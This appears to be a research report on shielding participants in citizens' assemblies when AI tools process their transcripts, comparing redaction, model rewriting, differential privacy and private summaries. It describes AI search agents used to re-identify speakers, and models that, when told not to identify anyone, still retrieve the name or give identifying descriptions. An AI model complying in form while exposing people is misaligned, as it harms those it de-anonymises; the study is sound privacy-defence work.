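Courts can override a provider's terms and a user's choices. In May 2025, the court hearing The New York Times's copyright infringement suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve consumer conversations it would otherwise have deleted. That general duty ended in September. In November, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to the news organisations suing it, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The people who wrote those conversations were not parties to the case.

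Ko and colleagues identified one of 30 masked conversations, so most of the 20 million would probably be hard to trace. Even if only one in a thousand could be traced, that would be 20,000 conversations. But the conversations go to the opposing parties in a lawsuit, which is much less dangerous than publishing them.

The dispute over logs continued in July 2026, when the Times and other news organisations asked the court to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of deleting conversation logs and concealing its tools for searching them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. At the start of November the parties were still waiting for the judge to rule on whether to decide the case without a trial, as Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

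### What local processing solves

An organiser can keep a transcript away from AI companies by running an open-weight model on its own computer. No AI company can then train on the transcript, lose it in a breach or hand it to a court. This is practical for some of the work. Mireshghallah and Li describe a browser tool that uses an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to find personal details before a user sends a message, with results comparable to those of GPT-4o.

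An organiser that processes transcripts locally must still protect its own files and logs, and a small civic group may secure them less well than a large cloud company would. A court could also order the organiser to disclose them. Local processing doesn't make the output any less revealing. A summary that mentions the only paramedic who lost a home to fire identifies that person just as easily if the organiser wrote it on a laptop, and everyone who downloads a locally fine-tuned model also gets whatever text it has memorised.

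### Does memorisation get too much attention?

Mireshghallah and Li argue that AI privacy research focuses too heavily on the memorization of training data. They used GPT-4.1 to classify 1,322 papers on AI privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. Of these, 48.4% dealt with leaks of training data and 43.6% with direct exposure of users' conversations. Only 5.8% studied the inference of personal attributes, 2.0% studied leaks through AI agents and similar systems, and 0.2% studied the use of models to gather scattered facts about a person.

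The counts overstate the interest in memorised text, because the first category also includes work on differential privacy, making models forget and model theft. A count of papers also doesn't show which harms are most common. But the 0.2% is striking, because search agents that gather scattered facts produced the most convincing identifications in Anthropic's interviews.

Mireshghallah and Li's argument is strongest for text that a general model saw only a few times. They say that exact reproduction of text seen fewer than four times has not posed a significant risk, which agrees with the Hubble results. Maricato's findings partly challenge this, because they show that exact text from particular documents can leak even when average leakage is low. Mireshghallah and Li do treat fine-tuning as a real danger, and later experiments support them.

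The distinction between memorisation and inference is harder to maintain for newer models such as Fable 5.2, which identified anonymous reviewers from what it had retained about them. The most important material a general model has memorised may therefore, for an assembly, be what the assembly's members have published elsewhere.

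## Comparative tests of redaction and rewriting

An organiser can redact or rewrite a transcript before releasing it, though it can't change what assembly members have published elsewhere. Redaction deletes or masks chosen words, usually names, places and dates. In rewriting, a model rephrases or generalises the text so that it reveals less about the speaker. In tests against search agents, redaction did poorly. Rewriting did better, but it sometimes changed the speaker's meaning.

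### One statement, four treatments

Suppose a member of an assembly on emergency housing says the following. (The speaker, the places and all the protected versions are invented.)

> I'm Maureen, I drive a school bus in Harwick. A lorry went into our house in March, so me and my two grandsons had eleven weeks in Beacon House. And the council's computer, um, it put us bottom of the list because I'd a wage coming in.

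The usual treatment is to mask named entities, meaning the names of people, places and organisations, along with items such as dates. Microsoft's free program Presidio does this, and would produce something like:

> I'm [PERSON], I drive a school bus in [PLACE]. A lorry went into our house in [DATE], so me and my two grandsons had [DURATION] in [PLACE]. And the council's computer, um, it put us bottom of the list because I'd a wage coming in.

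The bus, the grandsons and the lorry all remain in the redacted text. A search agent could look for news of a lorry hitting a bus driver's house, and the article would probably include the name and town that Presidio masked. The UK Data Service's *Anonymisation for text data*, guidance for researchers who deposit interviews in an archive, calls this "jigsaw identification".

One-pass rewriting gives a model the whole transcript and asks it once to remove anything identifying. Unlike Presidio, the model can generalise details that contain no name:

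> I drive a bus in a small town. A lorry hit our house earlier this year, so my two grandsons and I spent about three months in a hostel. The council's computer put us at the bottom of the list because I was still earning.

This version reads well, but a reader would still be able to find the article from the mention of the lorry. The model had to guess which details could identify the speaker, with no check on whether it was right.

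Repeated rewriting adds a check. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, used two models. One plays the attacker and tries to infer eight attributes of the speaker: age, sex, location, occupation, education, relationship status, income and place of birth. The other sees these guesses and changes the passages that gave the attributes away. The attacker then reads the new version without seeing the old one, and the cycle repeats until it can infer nothing more or reaches a set number of rounds. In the example, the first round might replace the bus with "transport". The attacker might still guess from the grandsons that the speaker is over 50, so the next round would remove them too:

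> I work in transport. A lorry hit our home earlier this year, so my family spent some time in temporary housing. The council's computer put us at the bottom of the list because I was still earning.

The lorry survives again, because it reveals none of the eight attributes.

Li and colleagues designed a system called AURA to find such details. It works in four steps:

1. A search agent tries to identify the speaker from the original transcript. A model then uses the agent's evidence to add further kinds of detail to the list of eight, such as accidents that made the news. It also lists the content that an analyst would want to keep.
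2. AURA runs repeated rewriting with the longer list, for up to five rounds, and compares the result with the original. Every passage that changed becomes a numbered gap.
3. A model writes four alternative sets of replacements. It can fill the gaps but can't alter any other words.
4. One model attacks each of the four versions, and another estimates how much useful content each has lost. AURA uses their scores to choose a version.

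After the second step, Maureen's statement might look like this:

> [1]. [2], so [3] had [4] in [5]. And the council's computer, um, it put us bottom of the list because I'd a wage coming in.

The version that AURA finally chose might be:

> I work in transport. We lost our home suddenly, so my family had a couple of months in emergency housing. And the council's computer, um, it put us bottom of the list because I'd a wage coming in.

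The last sentence is still in Maureen's own words, since the rewriting in the second step left it alone.

AURA prioritizes privacy over content when selecting a version. For each version, *C* is the number of details, out of five kinds, that are still too specific, *S* is the total severity of leaks across attributes, and *L* is the total content lost. AURA discards any version with *C* above 2 and selects the one with the lowest *S*, using *L* only to break ties. A version with *S* = 11 and *L* = 20 would therefore beat one with *S* = 12 and *L* = 9, even though it loses much more content for a tiny gain in privacy.

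### Tests against a model that guesses attributes

Staab and colleagues tested their rewriting method on comments by 426 Reddit users. GPT-4 inferred 86.7% of the users' known attributes from the original comments, 66.3% after redaction by Microsoft's commercial Azure service, 45.3% after three rounds of rewriting, and 41.6% after five.

A model given the attacker's guesses protected the text better in two rounds of rewriting than a model without them did in five. A model built only to paraphrase barely helped.

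The 41.6% overstates what the protected text leaks, because some of the attacker's correct guesses came from stereotypes. For example, it could guess that someone discussing lipstick was a woman even after rewriting removed every mention of her sex. The attacker also did best on broad facts. After three rounds, it still guessed the user's country correctly 46.1% of the time, but the city only 1.3% of the time, compared with 24.6% after Azure's redaction. The country is already known for an assembly, so the city figure is more relevant.

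The evidence against redaction comes from more than one laboratory. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, 2025) used a different test and found that Azure's tool failed to protect 74% of the information in a medical dataset.

Staab and colleagues also asked 50 people to rate protected texts. On a scale from 0 to 1, rewritten texts scored 0.89 for readability and 0.73 for keeping the original meaning, while texts redacted by Azure scored 0.38 and 0.47. The ratings for meaning fell with each round of rewriting, from 0.79 after one to 0.67 after three. Redaction might have done better with descriptive labels, such as the UK Data Service's recommended "[a local company]" in place of a company's name, instead of an X.

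### A search agent against 53 interviews

An attacker with web access can identify people from details that reveal none of the eight attributes. Li and colleagues tested defences against such an attacker on 53 Anthropic interviews. They had already used the attack from *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* to link each interview to a person or a small group. They protected the interviews in several ways and gave each version to three search agents. They counted an attack as successful if any name the agent proposed was correct.

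| Protection | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 | 40 | 27 | 95.6% |
| One-pass rewriting, detailed instructions | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5% |
| One-pass rewriting, brief instructions | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0% |
| Repeated rewriting | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA, eight attributes only | 8 | 14 | 10 | 72.7% |
| AURA, adaptive | 4 | 6 | 0 | 72.0% |

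All the AURA figures in the table come from versions that used GPT-4.1 to rewrite the text. Across four adaptive versions with different settings and models, the number of re-identifications ranged from 0 to 7, and utility from 69.4% to 76.1%. (The team also tried rewriting with differential privacy, which kept less content than AURA at every setting.)

The detailed instructions for one-pass rewriting specified what to preserve as well as what to remove, and they roughly doubled the number of re-identifications. An organiser who tells a chatbot which parts of a transcript matter may therefore get a less private result than one who only asks it to remove sensitive information.

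AURA's privacy gain seems to come from its longer list of risky details. When it used only the eight attributes, it allowed an average of 10.7 re-identifications, about as many as the 11 for repeated rewriting with the same model. Filling gaps instead of rewriting everything raised utility by 6.4 percentage points, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 12.7.

The numbers of interviews are small, so the score of 0 out of 53 is compatible with a true rate of up to 6.7%. Against the strongest attacker, adaptive AURA had six re-identifications and repeated rewriting had 12, but their confidence intervals overlap. The comparison also omits unaltered interviews, so it doesn't show how many attacks each method prevented.

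The test's design probably favours AURA. The test used the same kind of attack to select the interviews, identify what AURA should hide and evaluate the result. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by using a fourth model, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, to find the risky details for two of the adaptive versions, which did about as well as the others. But an agent that searches the web can't find what only a neighbour knows, so AURA might leave in details that a neighbour would recognise.

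The test included only identifiable interviews, so the rates show what might happen to the members whose stories are easiest to trace, not to an average participant.

In AURA's first step, the search agent reads the unprotected transcript and builds queries from it, so the search company may receive the details that the organiser is trying to hide. Running the language model on the organiser's own computer wouldn't prevent this.

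### How the researchers measured utility

The utility scores in the table measure whether someone could still connect a participant's background with what they said. Li and colleagues listed 340 facts about the participants' backgrounds, such as occupation and education, and 732 facts about how they used AI and what they thought of it. Within each interview, they paired every background fact with every fact about AI, which made 4,758 pairs. A pair survives only if a model can recover both facts from the protected text.

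Suppose an interview contains *P* background facts and *Q* facts about AI, and the protected version keeps *p* and *q* of them. The share of pairs that survive is:

(*p* / *P*) × (*q* / *Q*)

If the protected version keeps three of four background facts and nine of ten facts about AI, 27 of the 40 pairs remain, or 67.5%.

The adaptive version in the table did much better on one half of the score than the other, keeping 96.4% of the facts about AI but only 70.3% of the background facts. So an organiser who only wants to know which arguments came up would lose much less than the 72.0% suggests, while one who wants to know whether tenants and landlords made different arguments could lose more.

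The scores are also approximate, because the model that assigned them sometimes marked a fact as lost when it was still there. No one tested whether researchers would reach the same conclusions from the protected interviews as from the originals.

### Six defences on transcripts with known subjects

Wen and Li tested defences on 143 of their synthetic interviews. At least one of the 12 attackers (models with particular settings) had already identified each subject. These are the results for the five defences that change the text:

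| Protection | Characters changed | Average accuracy | Best single attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Entity masking | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Learned choice of passages, paraphrased | 0.91% | 48.4% | 72.7% |
| Entity masking and paraphrase | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Learned choice of passages, redacted | 2.64% | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| False details | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |

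The averages include weak models, one of which had no web access, and a serious attacker would choose a stronger one. Even against the best of these defences, the strongest attacker identified more than half of the subjects.

Wen and Li report that at least one of 12 attackers still succeeded on 85.3% of transcripts after entity masking. Kimi K3 alone had exactly the same rate, so the combined figure can be right only if the other 11 attackers identified no one whom Kimi K3 missed. That would be surprising, because with false details the 12 attackers together identified 99 people and the best one alone identified 81. The combined rate after masking may therefore be higher than 85.3%.

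For the learned choice of passages, the researchers used a model to analyse the attackers' searches and reasoning and mark the passages that had helped them. They then trained Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model small enough for an organiser to run locally, to mark such passages in new transcripts. Redacting those passages worked much better than entity masking, but it also removed about six times as much text, and the researchers did not compare the two methods with equal amounts removed. They also trained and tested the small model on interviews from the same generator, with the same eight questions, so it might do worse with an assembly, where people interrupt each other and tell stories out of order.

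Adding false details reduced re-identification accuracy the most, but several of the stronger models labelled the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person. False details could also lead an attacker to the wrong person. If the published version said that Maureen drove a taxi, for example, the attacker might identify a real taxi driver as her. Inventing facts about speakers in a public record would be hard to defend even if it prevented every re-identification.

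Tianshi Li and Jianing Wen worked on both AURA and this experiment, which did not test AURA as a defence. No outside group appears to have tested AURA as of December 2026. The weakness of redaction is better established because the Azure results come from other universities.

### Instructions to respect privacy

The sixth defence left the transcripts unchanged. Wen and Li still asked each model to identify the subject, but added a standing instruction not to identify anyone. Average accuracy fell from 75.1% to 21.6%, lower than with any change to the text.

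The instruction reduced correct answers by 71% in relative terms. It had a smaller effect on how often the subject's name appeared in the search results, which fell by 43%, from 76.6% of attempts to 43.8%.

This gap probably arises because a model can't tell which page will name someone until it has read the page. A query about a job and a research topic looks like ordinary background research. Once the name appears in the results, the model can easily leave it out of its answer, but it has already connected the transcript to the person. Under the instruction, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro never gave a correct name but still retrieved the correct name for 62% of the transcripts.

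A model can also follow the instruction and still help identify the person by giving a description that anyone could type into a search engine. It withheld a name in 989 of the 1,716 attempts, but in 58% of those it still described the subject, often with details such as occupation and employer.

The instruction had little effect on some models, and Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy rose slightly, from 42.7% to 47.6%. An attacker who runs their own model would leave the instruction out. Including it is still worthwhile when an organiser lets a model with web access sort or summarise a transcript, but the organiser should check the search log as well as the answer. Turning off web access is better protection, and sorting and summarising rarely need it.

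### Paraphrase against speaking style

Someone with a sample of Maureen's speech could try to identify her by her speech habits, as well as by the facts a search agent looks for. In October 2025, Aggazzotti and colleagues tested paraphrasing as a defence against this kind of attack. They used 1,944 pairs of transcripts from the Fisher telephone calls, arranged so that topic couldn't help the attacker. Each pair contained an ordinary automatic transcript and a paraphrased one, and the attacker had to decide whether they came from the same speaker.

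The paraphrasing models also had to shorten the text, change the length of utterances and replace personal details with fictional ones. GPT-4o-mini rewrote one utterance at a time. GPT-5 and Google's small Gemma 3 4B rewrote longer stretches together, so they could merge short remarks and remove acknowledgements such as "uh-huh". All three models reduced the attack's success to around chance. GPT-4o-mini's one-at-a-time rewriting protected speakers least. Gemma, which can run on a local computer, came close to GPT-5's level of protection.

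These results assume that the attacker has never seen a protected transcript. That is optimistic, because a public body might well announce which software it used. An attacker could then run the same software on speeches from council meetings and learn which speaking habits survive. Similar training made disguised voices much easier to match in the experiment by Garg and colleagues. Nobody knows whether paraphrased text would be as vulnerable, but Aggazzotti and colleagues accept that better-informed attacks may be more effective.

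The paraphrases also changed the content. On two measures of similarity in meaning, where identical transcripts score 1, GPT-5's paraphrases scored 0.70 and 0.74, and Gemma's scored 0.65 and 0.58. Models too small to follow the instructions scored about 0.5, so Gemma's scores are weak evidence that it preserved the meaning. The researchers warn that paraphrasing can lose nuance and sarcasm. GPT-5 also shortened the average utterance from 9.4 tokens to 5.6.

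AURA and paraphrase defend against different attacks. AURA leaves every unmasked word as the speaker said it, so a stylometric program could still count Maureen's "um" and "I'd a wage". A paraphrase could remove both but still mention the lorry, which could help identify her. Neither team tested its defence against the attack the other team studied. An organiser worried about both attacks would have to alter much more of the text.

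### People and models as redactors

Many archives and researchers still redact interviews by hand. In *Local Language Models for Context-Aware Adaptive Anonymization of Sensitive Text*, Adeseye, Isoaho and colleagues (2026) compared a human reviewer with two small models running offline, a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 4-billion-parameter Phi. The interviews came from two workplace studies. People conducted 82 of them and an AI conducted 93.

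The human reviewer rarely flagged anything by mistake, with a precision above 98%, but missed more indirect clues. Phi found 91.3% of the sensitive details in one study and 93.5% in the other, and 95% to 97% of the details it flagged were correct. Llama did worse than the reviewer in the AI-led interviews, where it missed the largest share of details. People were also better at recognising direct identifiers and the stronger indirect ones, such as a role that few people hold.

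The comparison is less solid than the 175 interviews suggest, because the researchers checked ten transcripts from each study and scaled up the results. They also didn't try to re-identify anyone. If a transcript contains 60 sensitive details, a model that finds 91.3% of them misses about five, and the lorry might be among them. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, a study of redaction in hospital notes, acknowledges the same limit in its scores, which measure how well software finds words to remove, not how easily someone could identify the patient from what remains.

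The Finnish Social Science Data Archive (FSD) ran a smaller test. Its staff added names, places and job titles to two interviews that researchers had already anonymised, then asked several of Microsoft's Copilot tools to find them. According to FSD's *AI for Verifying Text File Anonymisation* (2025), which the archive wrote with help from one of those tools, the same tool found place names that staff had left off their checklist but repeatedly missed the job title "head chef", and nobody could explain why.

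This tool made a more worrying mistake when FSD asked it to anonymise a whole interview. It left in a detailed work history because each job was common, though the combination might have identified the person. FSD thinks a researcher would probably have generalised the work history. The tools' results also varied from run to run.

FSD got the most practical results from a custom tool that only lists possible identifiers. The tool took less than a minute per file, and a person then decided what to change. Li and colleagues suggest a similar process for AURA, in which the software marks risky passages and a person writes the replacements. This seems manageable for an assembly with 34 transcripts. A consultation with 50,000 responses would need a much larger staff, or a review limited to the responses that the software rates as most risky.

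### What happens to testimony

Rewriting can attribute false statements to a speaker. When Li and colleagues showed raters original passages beside AURA's versions, the raters found false information in 13.1% of AURA's versions. If errors were independent, a member with ten rewritten passages would have a 75% chance of at least one false statement (1 − 0.869¹⁰). The rates were 18.8% for repeated rewriting and 31% to 50% for one-pass rewriting, but raters saw only 16 passages for each of these methods.

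The errors can look minor. In one case AURA changed a supervisor's suggestion to a colleague's, and in another it changed a student close to finishing a doctorate to someone who had recently finished a project. Neither change would harm a study of how people use AI, and such passages can count as successes under the utility score. In an assembly, though, the difference between advice from a manager and advice from a colleague might be the point of a story about pressure at work. In an example that Adeseye and colleagues present as a successful use of the method, the rewriting changed the legal briefings a speaker had attended to "privacy briefings".

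Generalising creates a different problem, because the rare circumstance that identifies a speaker can also make their evidence valuable. Maureen, for example, is bringing up two grandsons. If the assembly later recommends that housing officers treat grandparents as parents, her story may explain why, but the protected transcript would mention only a "family". The same could happen to the only wheelchair user in the room, or the only person who came to the country as a refugee. Generalising removes the most detail from the accounts of people whose experience the other members are least likely to share, so the record can represent them less fully even when it protects everyone's privacy equally.

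A fluent rewrite also hides that the text has been changed. Staab and colleagues count it as a success that raters found their rewritten comments typical of online writing, and Aggazzotti and colleagues prefer paraphrases that software can't recognise as machine-written. Those are sensible aims for someone posting under a pseudonym, but in a civic record a journalist could unknowingly quote a sentence no member ever said, and a minister could reply to it.

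Bracketed descriptions avoid this problem because readers can see where the speaker's words stop. The UK Data Service recommends marking replacements clearly and keeping a log of every change. An organiser that needs full rewriting could let members correct their own passages, then publish the text as a paraphrase, without quotation marks. The log should stay private if it records the original wording, because anyone who obtained it could reverse the changes.

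## Mathematical privacy guarantees for text

Tests of redaction or rewriting measure how well particular attackers did on particular transcripts. They can't cover a search agent that nobody has built yet, or a neighbour who already knows part of the speaker's story. Differential privacy covers both, because it limits how much one unit of data can change what an organiser releases, whatever else an attacker knows. Organisers of large consultations can meet that limit and still publish something useful, but it is much harder to meet when releasing a single speaker's words.

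### The definition

Suppose a program M takes a set of records D and releases something about them, with some randomness. Let D′ be the same set with one record added or removed. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible releases:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Under differential privacy, no result may become much more likely because one record is in the data. Epsilon (ε) sets the limit. A result may become at most 1.1 times as likely with an epsilon of 0.1, 2.7 times with 1, and about 22,000 times with 10. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases that break this limit, and is usually less than one divided by the number of records. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an epsilon below 1 as strong protection and one below 10 as a reasonable choice.

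That advice is generous. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain resident's record is in the data. Ignoring delta, the release can raise that probability to at most 73% with an epsilon of 1, or 99.995% with an epsilon of 10. Real attackers rarely get near these limits, which assume that the attacker knows every other record.

The simplest private release is a count with random noise added. If 12 members want more hostels, the organiser might publish 11 or 14. Software draws the noise so that the probability of an error of *x* is proportional to e^(−ε|*x*|). One person can change the true count by only one, which changes the probability of any published number by a factor of at most e^ε.

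Further analysis of a private release does not weaken its privacy guarantee. But each new release from the same records weakens the overall guarantee, and under basic composition the epsilons add up.

Differential privacy doesn't hide what a reader could learn about a person from other people's contributions. If a summary shows that nearly the whole town opposes a plan, a reader can guess that a particular resident opposes it too, whether or not that resident took part.

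### One token, one turn or one person

An epsilon means little until the organiser defines a record, which could be a token, a turn or everything one participant said. If each turn has an epsilon of 1, a student with 220 turns at the MIT assembly has a total epsilon of up to 220.

The same addition makes the guarantee too weak to be useful for rewriting. If a program uses an epsilon of 10 for each token, the total for a 200-token statement is 2,000. The limit is then e^2000, a number with 869 digits, so a published text could be certain with this statement and practically impossible without it. Tighter ways to add up epsilons help mainly when each one is small.

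Ponomareva and colleagues recommend protecting at least everything one user contributed, where possible. In a conversation, this does not cover what other people repeat. When Maureen, the invented bus driver, tells her group about the lorry, other members respond and the facilitator repeats the story, so it would remain in the transcript even if her own turns were removed. Ideally the protected unit would be the secret itself, wherever it appears, but the survey calls this unrealistic because software would have to recognise what is secret and where it begins and ends.

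Consultations have less of a problem here, since most people send in one response. Protecting each response then protects each person.

### Rewriting with a guarantee for each token

*DP-MLM* (Meisenbacher, Chevli and colleagues, 2024) applies differential privacy to the text itself. The program hides one token at a time and uses RoBERTa, a small language model that fills gaps, to score every possible replacement. The program limits the scores to a fixed range, then draws a token at random, favouring those with high scores. In the paper's example, a sentence about a cat on a mat becomes one about a kitten on a pillow.

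This is stricter than adding noise to a count. Each replacement must be almost equally likely whatever the original sentence was, so a strong guarantee for a whole statement would preserve almost nothing of what the speaker said.

Epsilon controls how strongly the draw favours good replacements. A token with score *u* has a probability proportional to e^(ε*u*/2*R*), where *R* is the width of the score range, so the best candidate can be at most e^(ε/2) times as likely as the worst. With an epsilon of 10, the best is at most 148 times as likely. RoBERTa has about 50,000 tokens, so even if one had the highest possible score and all the others had the lowest, the program would pick it only 0.3% of the time. With an epsilon of 140, the maximum ratio has 31 digits, and the program nearly always picks a good candidate.

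Li and colleagues tried DP-MLM on the 53 identifiable interviews they used to test AURA. The table shows how many people each search agent identified:

| Epsilon per token | Total for 200 tokens | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 6,000 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 11 | 13 | 3 |
| 140 | 28,000 | 8 | 10 | 4 |

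With DP-MLM at an epsilon of 10, the agents identified nobody, but the text kept 0.0% of its utility. At 140, they identified between 4 and 10 people, and utility reached 59.3%. Adaptive AURA has no formal guarantee but did better on both measures than DP-MLM at 140. DP-MLM's guarantee is so weak at that setting that an organiser would lose almost nothing by going without it.

The zeros in the first row are also not a privacy guarantee, because a total epsilon of 2,000 is too large to provide a useful one. The agents failed because the text had become useless to everyone, including analysts. A very large epsilon means that the mathematics doesn't rule out identifying the speaker, but it doesn't show that anyone can do so.

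Meisenbacher and colleagues' own tests show a similar loss of meaning. On a standard test of how well a model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, the score was 84.6 with the original text, 6.1 with an epsilon of 10 and 60.8 with an epsilon of 250. Their implementation also leaves common words such as "the" and "of" unchanged, so the guarantee doesn't cover these words, which stylometric programs count.

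### Private training and synthetic statements

An organiser could instead publish synthetic statements, which a model writes to resemble the originals as a group. Synthetic text isn't automatically private, because the model may have memorised the real statements. To prevent this, developers can change how the model trains:

1. For each record in a batch, the software calculates how that record would change the model's weights.
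2. It shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size.
3. It adds the changes together, adds random noise, and updates the model with the result.

Each record can then have only a limited effect on the model, and the noise hides most of it. The organiser can generate any number of statements from the finished model without weakening the privacy guarantee.

The largest demonstration of private training is Google's VaultGemma, a general model with 1 billion weights. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) trained it from scratch with an epsilon of at most 2. They gave it the beginnings of about a million training passages, and it completed none of them, even approximately. All the ordinary Gemma models they compared it with had memorised some text. But VaultGemma performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. On one set of trivia questions it scored 11%, compared with 40%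 for an ordinary Gemma of the same size.

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, which is less than most people say in an assembly. Some documents also appeared in the training data up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. A one-sequence document with seven copies therefore has a total epsilon of up to 14.

Most organisers couldn't train a model from scratch, but they could fine-tune an existing one privately on their own transcripts. This protects the transcripts, but not anything the model memorised earlier. Ponomareva and colleagues say that private fine-tuning typically needs at least tens of thousands of protected units. A consultation with 50,000 respondents might have enough, but an assembly of 100 would not.

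Private selection requires no training. The software divides the statements into groups and gives each group to a separate copy of a model, which predicts the next token of a similar statement. The software then combines the predictions, adds randomness, picks one token and repeats the process. Each token uses up some of the privacy budget, and this has limited earlier versions to small amounts of text, according to *Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language Models* (2025). One early system produced about 12 examples, and later ones have produced thousands.

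In another method, private evolution, a model invents candidate statements without seeing any real ones. The software matches each real record to the candidates most like it, adds noise to each candidate's count of matches, and has the model write variations on the candidates with the highest counts. Ponomareva and colleagues consider this the only method with a chance of producing images of reasonable quality from a very small dataset. A view that only one person holds would still get only that person's matches, which the noise could easily outweigh.

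A common complaint about private synthetic text is its poor quality. *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality* (2025) states its main finding in its title, and *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (2026), which proposes a new method, describes the output of older methods as often "repetitive or incoherent". Better models may fix the prose, and synthetic statements could then help a researcher test software or study broad patterns, though they will never be participants' actual testimony.

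### Summaries with a minimum group size

Organisers can also keep the transcripts private and release only summaries. The usual safeguard for summaries is a minimum group size, which means dropping any theme that too few people raised. This applies the idea behind k-anonymity, a rule that every combination of quasi-identifiers in a release must match at least *k* people. With *k* set at 5, a table could not include a row for the only paramedic from one village.

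Anthropic built a summary system of this kind, *Clio* (2024), to study how people use its chatbot. A model answers set questions about each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software groups similar answers and drops the small groups, and a model describes each remaining group in a few sentences. Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights. In 2026 the company let three outside research teams study about 250,000 conversations each. The researchers received only categories and percentages (Anthropic, *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026).

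Anthropic also had privacy specialists at Imperial College London attack the summaries for two weeks. They identified no users, but they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

A minimum group size can fail to hide a small group if readers can find its size by subtraction. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. The system suppresses the third category, but readers can infer that the one remaining conversation is "high". Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy harm unless it exposes an identifiable person or small group. That is sensible for anonymous users in a huge population. In an assembly of 100 with 70 members for a proposal and 29 undecided, the same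 subtraction reveals a lone opponent, and the other members probably know who it is.

Groups that meet a minimum size can also expose their members. If all six wheelchair users in an assembly say that they have been refused housing, a summary that requires groups of at least five can report this. Any reader who knows that a particular member uses a wheelchair then knows that this member was refused housing.

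Systems like Clio also depend on a model to leave out the right details. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio and recovered the diagnosis from up to 65% of synthetic medical conversations, or 17% when the copy ran on Claude models, with almost no errors. Anthropic considers such an attack on its real system possible but extremely difficult.

### Summaries with a formal guarantee

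Google researchers designed Urania as a differentially private alternative to Clio. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, add noise at each point where one conversation could affect the result:

1. The software finds the centres of groups of similar conversations by a private method, and assigns each conversation to the nearest centre.
2. It adds noise to the size of each group and drops those below a threshold.
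3. A model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list. The software adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most common.
4. A model writes the summary from these keywords alone, without seeing the conversations.

The total epsilon is the sum of those for the centres, sizes and keywords, plus 1 in these experiments for drawing up the keyword list. Liu and colleagues measured how many of the topics in ordinary, non-private summaries also appeared in Urania's:

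| Total epsilon per conversation | Topics covered |
|---|---|
| No limit | 90.7% |
| 17 | 72.3% |
| 14 | 46.1% |
| 8 | 27.1% |
| 5 | 7.8% |

The step from 17 to 14 removed 11% of the summaries but reduced topic coverage by 36%. This suggests that whole kinds of conversation disappeared, although the researchers couldn't tell which. A language model comparing the two sets of summaries chose the private ones 62% to 70% of the time, so a summary can read well while leaving out most of what people discussed.

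The guarantee protects single conversations, so people who had several get less protection. In Annamalai and colleagues' test, the attack on Urania was right 15% to 51% of the time with an epsilon of 25, depending on the model, compared with 100% for Clio. With an epsilon of 50, it was right 58% to 100% of the time. Kairouz worked on both Urania and the attack. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes Google's later use of Urania on real requests to its image generator.

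A newer Google system, *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), keeps more detail. It turns the questions analysts want to ask into the columns of a table, then releases a synthetic table with roughly the same combinations of answers as the real data. Chen, Ni and colleagues tested it on 838,000 chatbot conversations with epsilons of 1, 5 and 10 per conversation. Analysts' software answered 53% to 63% of factual questions correctly from SHIP's tables, compared with 6% to 7% from Urania's summaries.

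The comparison gives SHIP an advantage, because the questions suited a table and the answer key used the same three-level system of categories as SHIP. SHIP did best with an epsilon of 1, the strictest setting, so most of its errors probably came from something other than the privacy noise. This is encouraging evidence for organisers that a large consultation could publish useful cross-tabulations, such as the concerns raised by tenants and by landlords, with a strong privacy guarantee for each response.

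However, SHIP's smallest dataset had 10,000 records, and rare categories still fell below the method's privacy threshold. SHIP prompts a model to suggest the missing categories from general knowledge, which can restore a familiar minority opinion but probably not an argument that nobody has made before.

### One dissenter among 100 members

Suppose 1% of participants want the council to close its hostels. That is one person in an assembly of 100 and 500 people in a consultation of 50,000.

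If the organiser drew up the list of possible views in advance, it can publish a noisy count for each. With an epsilon of 1, the assembly's published count for closing the hostels will be at least one 73% of the time if the dissenter exists, and 27% of the time if nobody holds the view. This protects the dissenter, but readers can't tell whether there was any dissent. In the consultation, the published count will nearly always be within five of 500.

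More often, the organiser learns what the views are from the transcripts. Merely listing a view could then expose the only person who holds it, so the software must drop views whose noisy counts fall below a threshold. With an epsilon of 1 and a threshold of 10, a view held by one person has about a 1 in 11,000 chance of appearing, and a view needs 13 supporters to have a 99% chance.

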